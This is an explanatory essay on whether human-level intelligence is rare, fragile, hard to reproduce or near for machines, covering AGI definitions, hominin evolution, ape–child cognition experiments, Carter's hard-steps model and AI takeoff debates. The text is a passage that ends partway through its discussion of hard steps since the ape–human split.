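# Is human-level intelligence rare and fragile, and could machines surpass it within decades?

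## What does it mean to call human-level intelligence rare, fragile or hard to reproduce?

Human-level intelligence is the general mental ability that people have and, so far as anyone knows, no other species has had to the same degree. It includes language, planning, mathematics, guessing what other people intend, and learning trades that no ancestor practised. This ability appeared once, after life had existed on Earth for about four billion years. Computer scientists have been trying to build machines with the same ability since the mid-twentieth century. Two views of whether they will succeed are based on different evidence.

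One argument that human-level intelligence is rare comes from evolution, which has produced an immense number of species but intelligence of this kind only once, and very late. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that minds like ours depend on a series of improbable events, so they never arise on most planets where life begins. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) describes his argument and the replies to it. On this view, if the only known case took so much time and luck, it would be surprising if a company could reproduce it by buying more chips. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) makes a related argument about AI. He argues that general intelligence draws on evolutionary history, bodily experience, law and economic life as well as computation, and that enlarging today's systems adds only computation.

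The essayist Scott Alexander takes the opposite view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026). He argues that GPT-6, the current generation of OpenAI's language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model in the series will surpass humans. Nothing known about intelligence makes the human level a natural stopping place. Evolution reached that level by unplanned trial and error, so engineers, who can plan, ought to reach it faster.

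Alexander was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that intelligence is not a single quantity by which animals, people and machines can be ranked. Pinker argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly. This is a good objection to careless talk of a "human level", and a reason to define the phrase before asking who has reached it.

### Human-level general intelligence and AGI

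Human-level general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability.

The definition includes "learn" because a fixed stock of skills, however large, is not what makes people adaptable. Bakshi likewise defines general intelligence as a capacity to acquire competence in any domain, given enough time and information. "Nearly the whole range" refers to breadth, which is separate from how well a system does any one thing. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely coherent.

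"About as well as people do" is imprecise, since people differ in ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks as its standard, and reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems with superhuman ability across virtually all domains. Other researchers compare machines with a well-educated adult, or with the best professionals in each field. Surveys of AI researchers often use an even stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

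Two groups of researchers who looked at language models from about the same period show how much the choice of test matters. Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI had already arrived. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they reason that no individual human knows everything or can do every task, so nobody should demand that of a machine. They would judge machines by the kind of evidence we accept from one another, which they arrange in three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They argue that the leading models have cleared the first two tiers and that most humans get no further.

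In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted the test batteries that psychologists use on people. They divided general intelligence into ten abilities, weighted them equally, and defined 100% as the score of a machine with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story after a delay or a correction that a user made last week. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these scores are more useful for showing how the test works than for judging current machines.

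A person with GPT-5's profile would be something like a gifted mathematician with severe amnesia. Chen and his colleagues would presumably call such a person generally intelligent. Under the scoring of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 is a little over halfway to the human level. The two groups could agree about every answer GPT-5 gave and still disagree about whether it had reached that level, because they disagree about which failures are disqualifying.

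The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, signed the paper with Hendrycks and later joined a reply to the *Nature* comment. In the longer version of that reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on well-known tests is a weaker standard. They have a point about the history of the word, but history cannot settle which standard is more useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also warns that, in practice, when AGI just means matching human performance on a set of tasks, whoever makes the claim usually picks the tasks and often the humans used for comparison.

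Public claims that AGI has arrived seldom include a definition or a test. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Forecasts also depend on wording. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the definition and the framing of the question.

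### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who doubt that machines will soon match humans may say that human intelligence is "special", or that it is "no accident we are alone". Such remarks can mean any of four things.

Human-level intelligence is *rare* if evolution seldom produces it across lineages and planets, even where life has had billions of years. The evidence comes from fossils, living animals and perhaps one day from other worlds.

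Human-level intelligence is *fragile* if it is easily lost once present. A species that has it can die out. A population can survive but lose knowledge its ancestors had, or evolve smaller brains because the benefits of large ones no longer outweigh the extra food they require. Evidence of one kind of loss is not evidence of the others.

Human-level intelligence is *hard to reproduce* if engineers would need enormous effort, or understanding they lack, to build a machine that has it. Their method would not have to copy how the brain works or how it evolved.

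Human-level intelligence is *distant* if machines will not surpass it soon. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date when people widely use it and the date when it visibly changes the economy. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. In what follows, "distant" refers to the first of these dates.

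The four claims don't have to follow from one another, though they seem to. Flight shows that a trait can evolve rarely without being fragile, be fragile without being hard for engineers to copy, and be hard to copy without being a long way off.

Animals have evolved powered flight only a few times. Insects were flying more than 300 million years ago. Pterosaurs (a group of extinct reptiles), birds and bats each evolved flight separately and much later, bats perhaps 50 million years ago. But an ability that rarely evolves may still be very durable, and insects have kept flying through several mass extinctions.

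Birds that settle on islands without predators have repeatedly and quickly lost the ability to fly, as the dodo did. Biologists can learn from this how much of a burden wings are to maintain, but an engineer in 1900 could not have learned from it how difficult an aeroplane was to build, because the engineer was not going to build a bird. A bird's wings supply both lift and thrust, whereas the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane got its lift from fixed wings and its thrust from propellers driven by a petrol engine. Noah Smith notes in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that an aeroplane will never flap its wings, yet it flies higher and faster than any bird.

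A hard problem can also be close to being solved. Its difficulty depends on the total effort it takes, while the time left depends on how much of that effort remains and how many people are working on it. Inventors had failed at powered flight for centuries, and the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 of injuries from a crash. A newspaper reader that year could fairly have called powered flight hard, but the Wright brothers achieved it seven years later.

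Rejecting one of these claims also doesn't require rejecting the others. Intelligence might evolve on every second planet with oceans, yet engineers might fail to reproduce it for a thousand years if it depends on something that natural selection handles well and designers do not.

The comparison with flight shows that the four claims are logically separate, but it is not useful for much else. Flight evolved several times, whereas human-level intelligence has one known origin. It was also easy to see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground, and it is harder to tell whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence. Judging whether any of the four claims is true of intelligence requires evidence about intelligence itself.

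### The chronology of life on one clock

Much of that evidence concerns timing. The oldest fossil traces of life are about 3.7 to 3.9 billion years old, according to Nautilus, and genome comparisons suggest that the last common ancestor of all living things may be as old as 4.0 to 4.2 billion years. If life began roughly four billion years ago and that span is compressed into a single day, from midnight to midnight, an hour stands for about 167 million years and a second for about 46,000.

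| Event | Years before the present | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | about 4 billion | 00:00 |
| Oxygen builds up in the air | about 2.4 billion | 09:36 |
| Complex cells, which have a nucleus | by about 1.6 billion | by 14:24 |
| First animals | about 600 million | 20:24 |
| The human lineage parts from that of chimpanzees and bonobos | 6 to 7 million | between 23:57:29 and 23:57:50 |
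| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | six and a half seconds to midnight |

The early entries are the least certain. Complex cells arose sometime in the Proterozoic, which ran from 2.5 billion to 540 million years ago, and some fossils from that era look like complex cells but don't clearly belong to the lineage that survives today. Moving that entry by several hours would not change the overall pattern. For most of the day, the Earth has only single-celled life. Animals are present for less than four hours, the human lineage for under three minutes, and electronic computers, which are about eighty years old, for less than two thousandths of a second.

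Carter takes this lateness as a sign that intelligence had to wait for several "hard steps", changes so improbable that the expected wait for them is longer than the planet stays habitable. The clock cannot by itself support him, because it ends when somebody draws it. Any species that works out its planet's history soon after evolving will find itself in the last few seconds, whether the planet has another hundred million years of life ahead or another ten billion. The Sun, according to Nautilus, has around five billion years before it begins to run out of fuel. To judge whether humans came late, we have to compare their arrival with the whole period in which they could have arrived.

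### What a winner can learn from winning

The problem with the clock is a mild observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist.

Suppose, for example, that a reporter wants to know whether one in ten lottery tickets wins or only one in ten million. She interviews only winners, and each truthfully says, "I bought a ticket and it won." She would be certain to hear this under either set of odds, so the interviews give her no reason to prefer one answer to the other. If she had instead picked a ticket-holder at random and found that they had won, she would have had strong evidence for the one-in-ten odds, because that result is a million times more probable under them.

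People who reflect on the origin of their own intelligence are in the same position as the interviewed winners. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Bostrom apply this point to the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. Observers will find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however hard it is for such life to evolve, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. Human existence alone therefore can't show whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

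Humans were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, so that fact alone does not show how easily it evolves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence in facts that human existence did not guarantee, such as the timing of the main events in evolution and the separate appearance of similar abilities in distant lineages. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning applies. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence does count as evidence, and it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers for that person to be.

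## What changed between apes and humans, and was it a small step?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, but neither species writes, farms or does algebra. They shared ancestors with us until 6 to 7 million years ago. Whatever gives people their extra abilities probably evolved after that, in less than 0.2% of the time since life began. That is about 260,000 generations, at 25 years each. Some AI researchers conclude that the last step to human intelligence must have been small. Others reply that a small step can still be an unlikely one, and both sides need to explain what the step was.

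### From the first hominins to the first farms

Hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos, walked upright for millions of years before their brains grew much. *Australopithecus*, which lived in Africa between about 4 and 2 million years ago, had a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Early members of our genus, *Homo*, had noticeably larger brains by about 2 million years ago. The average human brain today is about 1,350 cubic centimetres.

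| Change | Years before the present | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the lineage of chimpanzees and bonobos | 6 to 7 million | Genomes and early fossils |
| Stone tools | 3.3 million (disputed), or 2.6 to 3 million | Lomekwi in Kenya; later sites in Kenya and Ethiopia |
| Brains clearly larger than those of *Australopithecus* | about 2 million | Skulls of early *Homo* |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |
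| Shell beads | at least 142,000 | Bizmoune Cave in Morocco |
| Engraved pigment | 77,000 to 100,000 | Blombos Cave in South Africa |
| Farming | about 11,500 | Seeds and animal bones from south-west Asia |

Tools and brains did not advance together. The Lomekwi tools are older than any known member of *Homo*, so if the date is right, a hominin with a brain not much bigger than an ape's probably made them. Brains had been about as large as ours for more than 100,000 years before anyone made the Bizmoune beads, but brain shape was still changing. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues compared casts of the inside of fossil skulls and found that the rounded form of present-day brains emerged gradually and was complete only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

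Children whose recent ancestors were all hunter-gatherers learn to read and do algebra at school as other children do. Farming therefore did not require a new kind of brain, and changes in inherited ability explain little of the growth in human power over the past 12,000 years, from villages to nuclear reactors.

### Did modern behaviour begin suddenly?

The archaeological record in Europe once seemed to show a sudden change in human behaviour. *Homo sapiens* arrived there about 45,000 years ago or a little earlier, and cave paintings, ivory figurines, flutes and finely made bone tools appear within several thousand years. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brains of people who already looked much like us, and probably made fully modern language possible. If he is right, the final step to modern intelligence was small, because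 it took only one mutation.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They reviewed the behaviours that archaeologists treat as signs of a modern mind, such as making blades and bone points, fishing, using pigment and exchanging goods over long distances. These behaviours appear in Africa at different dates, spread over more than 200,000 years. McBrearty and Brooks argued that Europe's revolution was the arrival of people who had gradually acquired these behaviours elsewhere.

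Later finds have mostly supported McBrearty and Brooks. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya were collecting pigment and making tools from obsidian, a volcanic glass, that came from tens of kilometres away. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, somebody cut a notch to join two logs about 476,000 years ago, before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026) dates behaviourally modern humans to about 77,000 years ago, the age of some of the engraved pigment from Blombos. That date is reasonable for objects that nearly everyone accepts as symbolic, but modern behaviour began earlier.

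Genetic evidence also counts against Klein's proposal. All living human populations have full language, so the capacity for it is probably older than the earliest lasting division between them. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) date that division to about 135,000 years ago, and some geneticists date it earlier. Klein had also pointed to FOXP2, which affects speech, as the kind of gene that might have mutated, but Neanderthals turned out to have the same two changes in its protein that distinguish humans from chimpanzees.

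The gradual account, in which no single late mutation explains human intelligence, fits more of the evidence than Klein's does. Klein's supporters can still point out that beads and pigments are scattered before 100,000 years ago, vanish from some regions for long periods, and become common only after about 50,000 years ago. But growing populations could produce the same pattern, because larger groups keep more inventions in use. Wood, hide and song also leave few traces, so the oldest surviving ornament gives only a minimum age for the kind of mind that made it.

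### A primate brain with more neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked whether the human brain is built differently from those of other primates. She and Roberto Lent developed a way to dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei from neurons, and count a sample. In 2009, their group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The figure is approximate because the sample was small.

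Among rodents, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain weight. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Among primates, neurons stay nearly the same size, so doubling brain weight roughly doubles the number of neurons. The human brain has about as many neurons as this rule predicts for a primate brain of its weight. The same rule predicts about 28 billion for a chimpanzee, a third as many as a human has.

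Human ancestors therefore needed more of the brain tissue that primates already had, rather than a new type, and enough food to run it. Klotz notes that the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight and uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. Herculano-Houzel argues that a great ape living on raw food cannot eat for enough hours a day to support both a large body and as many neurons as a human has, and that cooking removed this limit. Archaeologists still disagree about when hominins began to cook regularly.

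Some of the genetic changes behind this growth may have been simple. The gene ARHGAP11B, which arose on the human lineage when part of an older gene was duplicated, increases the number of cells that produce neurons. When Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmoset fetuses, they developed a larger and more folded cortex, though nobody has shown that this would have made the animals cleverer.

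Neuron counts don't measure how neurons connect, and two brains with the same number of neurons could work quite differently. To find out whether humans simply have more of everything apes have, researchers have to compare what apes and people can do.

### What young children do better than apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. Some were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following somebody's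 gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

The researchers wanted to test two explanations of human cognition. If people have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning, children should beat apes by a similar margin on physical and social tasks. The researchers' own "cultural intelligence hypothesis" is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, which children use to acquire everything else. It predicts that small children will be ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones.

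| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to the cup that hides a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The results fit the cultural hypothesis well. The largest gap between the children and the apes came when they watched a person solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves. Most of the children succeeded, but very few of the apes did.

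The equal scores on the physical tasks may not reflect equal physical understanding. Participants could get some answers right by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which may have hidden some of the difference between children and apes. The children did better than the apes on tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Humans also designed and ran the tests, although the team cites earlier work in which the tester's species made no significant difference.

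Age is a harder problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years of growth ahead. By age ten, children also do far better than chimpanzees on physical problems. Culture may explain that, since ten-year-olds have had years of teaching, but so may the growth of a much larger brain. The experiment shows that the social advantage comes early, but not how much general ability develops later.

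### Culture that builds on itself

Apes also have some culture. In *Chimpanzee material culture*, the primatologist William McGrew reports that different chimpanzee communities have different sets of tools, and that their surroundings do not explain all the differences. He calls the gap between chimpanzees' food-getting technology and that of human foragers "surprisingly narrow". But anthropologists call human culture cumulative because its traditions build on one another, which chimpanzee traditions rarely do. After enough generations, human traditions contain things that no individual could have invented.

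The difference between apes and humans could have started small. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then passes it to one other learner. The expected number of people who ever have the skill, counting its inventor, is 1/(1 − *p*). That average is 10 people when *p* is 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. So when copying is already accurate, a modest gain in accuracy gives people far more time to improve the skill before it is lost. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses this result, from the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

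The scores from the ape experiment should not be used in this formula, because the apes saw each demonstration briefly and had three problems to solve, whereas a young wild chimpanzee may watch its mother crack nuts for years. The formula also assumes one pupil for each teacher. With several pupils, a skill can survive much poorer copying, which is one reason group size matters and small isolated groups can lose skills.

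Language probably raised the accuracy of copying more than anything else did, since a speaker can explain a step that a learner has missed. It also lets people describe things that are out of sight. But language left no direct record before writing, and researchers cannot say whether it came early and drove brain growth or came late and depended on it. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills came after the early *Homo erectus* of 1 to 2 million years ago. The brains of these early humans seem to have grown in childhood much as chimpanzees' do, and their groups left few signs that their customs differed.

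Culture could also have changed the brain. Once a group depends on shared skills, children who learn them well have an advantage. Better tools and cooking then supply more energy for larger brains, and larger brains learn more. If hominins entered such a cycle, the change that started it might have been much smaller than the current difference between humans and apes.

### Does a recent ability have to be a simple one?

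In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), a paper on AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive its surroundings and move about in them. He pointed out that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first vertebrates, whereas people began farming less than 20,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago.

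In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests as well as an adult, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explains this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People think walking is easier than chess because everybody can walk.

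The African finds suggest that hominins have been reasoning in a human way for more than 100,000 years. But even 3 million years would be only about 1% of the time animals have been seeing and moving.

Elapsed time may not measure difficulty. For most of the three billion years that Brooks counted, no animals existed that could perceive or move in the way he meant. Some of the delay may have come from a lack of oxygen, and some may have occurred because changing offered no advantage. A late ability may also reuse older ones. For example, people may reason about numbers with circuits that evolved for judging space. Brooks's conclusion that reasoning is simple applies only once perception and movement are in place, so an engineer who tries to build reasoning without them cannot assume that it will be easy.

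Moravec's paradox also compares a narrow mental skill, such as playing draughts, with a broad physical one. A program can play draughts well without having anything close to human-level general intelligence. The evolutionary age of an ability has also only partly predicted how hard it is for computers. Vision is one of the old abilities that Moravec expected to be hard to program, but neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs during the 2010s. Walking over rough ground and handling unfamiliar objects have taken longer.

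On the opposing reading, the last step was short but came late because it needed a rare combination of conditions. Hominins had hands freed by upright walking, a primate brain dense with neurons, a diet rich enough to feed it, and long childhoods among adults willing to share what they knew. Other animals have some of these, but perhaps no other lineage had them all at once. The size of the last step therefore doesn't show how likely the full combination was to arise.

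The two readings lead to different predictions. If reasoning is easy to add to good perception and movement, many animals should have been close to human-level intelligence for a long time. Chimpanzees' scores on the physical tasks fit this, but they leave unexplained why so many capable mammals and birds never took the step. If the step needed a rare combination of ingredients, these should turn up separately in different animals and have appeared at long intervals in the human lineage. The gap of more than 3 million years between the Lomekwi tools and the Bizmoune beads fits the prediction of long intervals. The evidence for a rare combination is still weaker than it looks, because a supporter can name some missing ingredient for every species that failed, and with only one success to study, nobody can check which ingredients were necessary.

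### Why chimpanzees have no civilisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, makes a bolder claim, that the hominin record is evidence against theories in which each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' (Herrmann and colleagues say about three times the size of great apes'), yet humans landed on the Moon without needing brains a hundred times larger.

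Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the improvement must have come from better "algorithms", the procedures by which a brain processes information, rather than from a larger brain. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of an *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to make a human, he argues, evolution would have taken much less time.

Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its existing work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system, and the brain would shrink. Brains grew over hominin evolution, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He concedes that we can learn very little from this about how large the returns were.

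The brain's need for food weakens the argument from size. Selection enlarges an organ quickly only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and hominins needed more food for every extra neuron. If food set the limit, as Herculano-Houzel believes, brains would have grown slowly even if size was most of what mattered. But her neuron counts do not refute Yudkowsky, because a brain that follows the ordinary primate pattern could still have new connections.

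Yudkowsky himself also raises the problem of how much of the human advantage to credit to better individual brains. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pool knowledge across centuries. The more of their advantage comes from this pooling, the less can come from better brains. Hominins may have crossed a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate, and no lineage can cross that threshold twice. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that they crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that so young a species has passed all of them. Whether any remain would matter for how far machines could surpass people.

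Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, questions whether the comparison with chimpanzees reveals much about brains. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that AI will probably improve continuously rather than in a single leap. In a passage that Ngo quotes at length, he says that chimpanzees were not mainly selected for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Natural selection does not favour traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even when the group gains a great deal. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was no strong selection pressure for those changes.

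On this view, hominin power grew suddenly because of a change in what evolution selected for. Chimpanzees are poor engineers because they were not selected for engineering, much as racehorses were not bred to pull ploughs. AI developers try to make each system more useful than the last, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly in AI than it did among apes.

Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture. Advanced cultural skills may bring little benefit to a species without near-human general and social abilities (40%), selection may not favour them even though they are useful (45%), or they may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). He calls these probabilities very rough. Only the second is Christiano's explanation. Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.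 But he notes that chimpanzees evolved some altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. If simple culture would have helped them even more, it is odd that it did not evolve in the same way.

Ngo also questions the comparison with engineers, because they too can overlook simple and powerful ideas, even when they are trying to build something useful. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons* (1969). He suspects that nobody would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

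One commenter on Ngo's essay replied that simple changes to chimpanzees must exist, because humans evolved somehow. The exception would be if many mutations, each useless without the others, happened together by accident. We can't rule out such an accident from the fact that humans exist, just as we can't work out a lottery's odds from a winner's ticket. But the hominin record makes it unlikely, because upright walking, stone tools, larger brains and symbolic objects appeared over millions of years, and hominins survived at every stage without the later changes.

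Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated *Takeoff speeds* at length in writing but did not reach agreement. Ngo imagines an experiment that would help settle their disagreement about evolution, though it would take too long to run. Breeders would select monkeys over many generations for progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than hominins did. If instead culture is of little use below some level of general ability, they should show little progress for a long time and then advance quickly. Ngo leans slightly towards the second outcome.

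Dogs are a rough substitute. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and that people have, in a sense, selected dogs to live in human society. Selection can evidently improve social understanding without producing a large brain, which somewhat supports Christiano. But dogs have not developed cumulative culture, and nobody has bred them for it.

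## Does the late arrival of intelligence on Earth show that it is rare?

Whether human intelligence evolved late depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable. The Sun will last for billions more years, but it grows brighter as it ages. Most climate models predict that the extra heat will make the Earth unfit for plants and animals in about one billion years, though in some models this takes nearly two. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so if one billion years remain, its habitable lifetime is about 5.5 billion years and humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through.

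Carter argued that the late arrival of intelligence on Earth is a sign that it was very improbable. His argument still has defenders, but geologists and biologists have recently challenged it by pointing out that for most of its history Earth could not have supported people.

### Carter's three timescales

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) set out Carter's reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* before they criticise it. Carter compared three lengths of time. The arrival time is how long humans took to appear after the Earth formed, which he rounded to about 5 billion years. He took the habitable lifetime to be the Sun's whole steady life, about 10 billion years. The intrinsic time is how long evolution would need, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. Nobody knows the intrinsic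 time, so Carter tried to infer it from the other two.

Suppose the intrinsic time is, say, 50 million years, much shorter than the habitable lifetime. Intelligence should then have appeared while the Earth was young. Carter could think of no reason for a long delay, so he rejected this case.

The intrinsic time could instead be about as long as the habitable lifetime. That would fit the facts, but it would be a strange coincidence, because the Sun's lifetime depends on its mass and on nuclear fusion, which have nothing obvious to do with how fast brains evolve. The intrinsic time could have been a million years or a trillion trillion. Carter thought such a match much less plausible than the other cases and would have accepted it only if evidence had ruled them out.

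The remaining possibility is that the intrinsic time is much longer than the habitable lifetime. Most planets then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it is at least as likely to appear in the second half of the habitable period as in the first. Observers on those planets will therefore usually find, as we do, that their arrival time is of the same order as the habitable lifetime. Carter accepted this possibility and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

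The argument relies on when humans appeared as well as on the fact that they exist, which observers were bound to find. In slides on the subject, Shulman imagines that intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. That would be very likely if intelligence were very easy to evolve and very unlikely if it were hard. Humans did not arrive that early, which is some evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. But Carter reached his conclusion by elimination, so it fails if something did delay our arrival.

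### Why very hard steps look alike

Carter supposed that intelligence took so long to arrive because it required one or two hard steps, each expected to take longer than the planet lasts. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last stage in the development of the human brain. Easy steps may also be necessary, but they happen soon enough not to matter.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with an example. Someone has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The average time needed to open a lock ranges from 36 seconds for the easiest to 100 hours for the hardest. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and we hear only about the successes.

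| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

The fourth lock usually takes 10 hours to open and the fifth takes 100, but in successful attempts they take about the same time, because each is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. The extra difficulty makes success rarer but barely changes the timing when an attempt succeeds. From the successful attempts we could tell that the first two locks were easy, but not whether the last one normally takes ten hours or ten thousand years.

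The same reasoning applies to planets. If each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening per year, then among the planets where all of them happen, every possible set of dates is about equally likely. The dates behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line representing the habitable lifetime and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the *m*th of *n* hard steps should come, on average, *m*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025) gives this formula in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*.

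With four hard steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.5 billion years, the steps are expected 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years after the start. If the start is the Earth's formation, those dates are about 3.4, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.1 billion years ago, and the Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years after the last step. The actual record is fairly close to this. Life left traces by 3.7 billion years ago, oxygen built up about 2.4 billion years ago, complex cells had appeared by about 1.6 billion years ago, and humans are recent.

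This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each predicted date has a standard deviation of about a billion years. Many other histories and other numbers of steps would also have fitted. Carter at first allowed only one or two steps because he thought the Earth was less than halfway through its habitable lifetime. After climate modellers shortened their estimates of that lifetime, Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four, and Carter revised his own figure to five or six. David Waltham later found that even twelve steps were statistically compatible with the dates.

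The spread also weakens a popular argument that life must start easily because it started early on Earth. Hanson (1998) replied in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the origin of life could still have been a hard step. If there were four hard steps, the first would happen within 400 million years on about a quarter of the planets that completed all four. An early start is therefore only mild evidence that life begins easily.

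### How many hard steps could there have been since the apes?

The same mathematics limits how much of recent human evolution could have depended on this kind of luck. Suppose that there were five hard steps in all, and that the last two happened in the roughly 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

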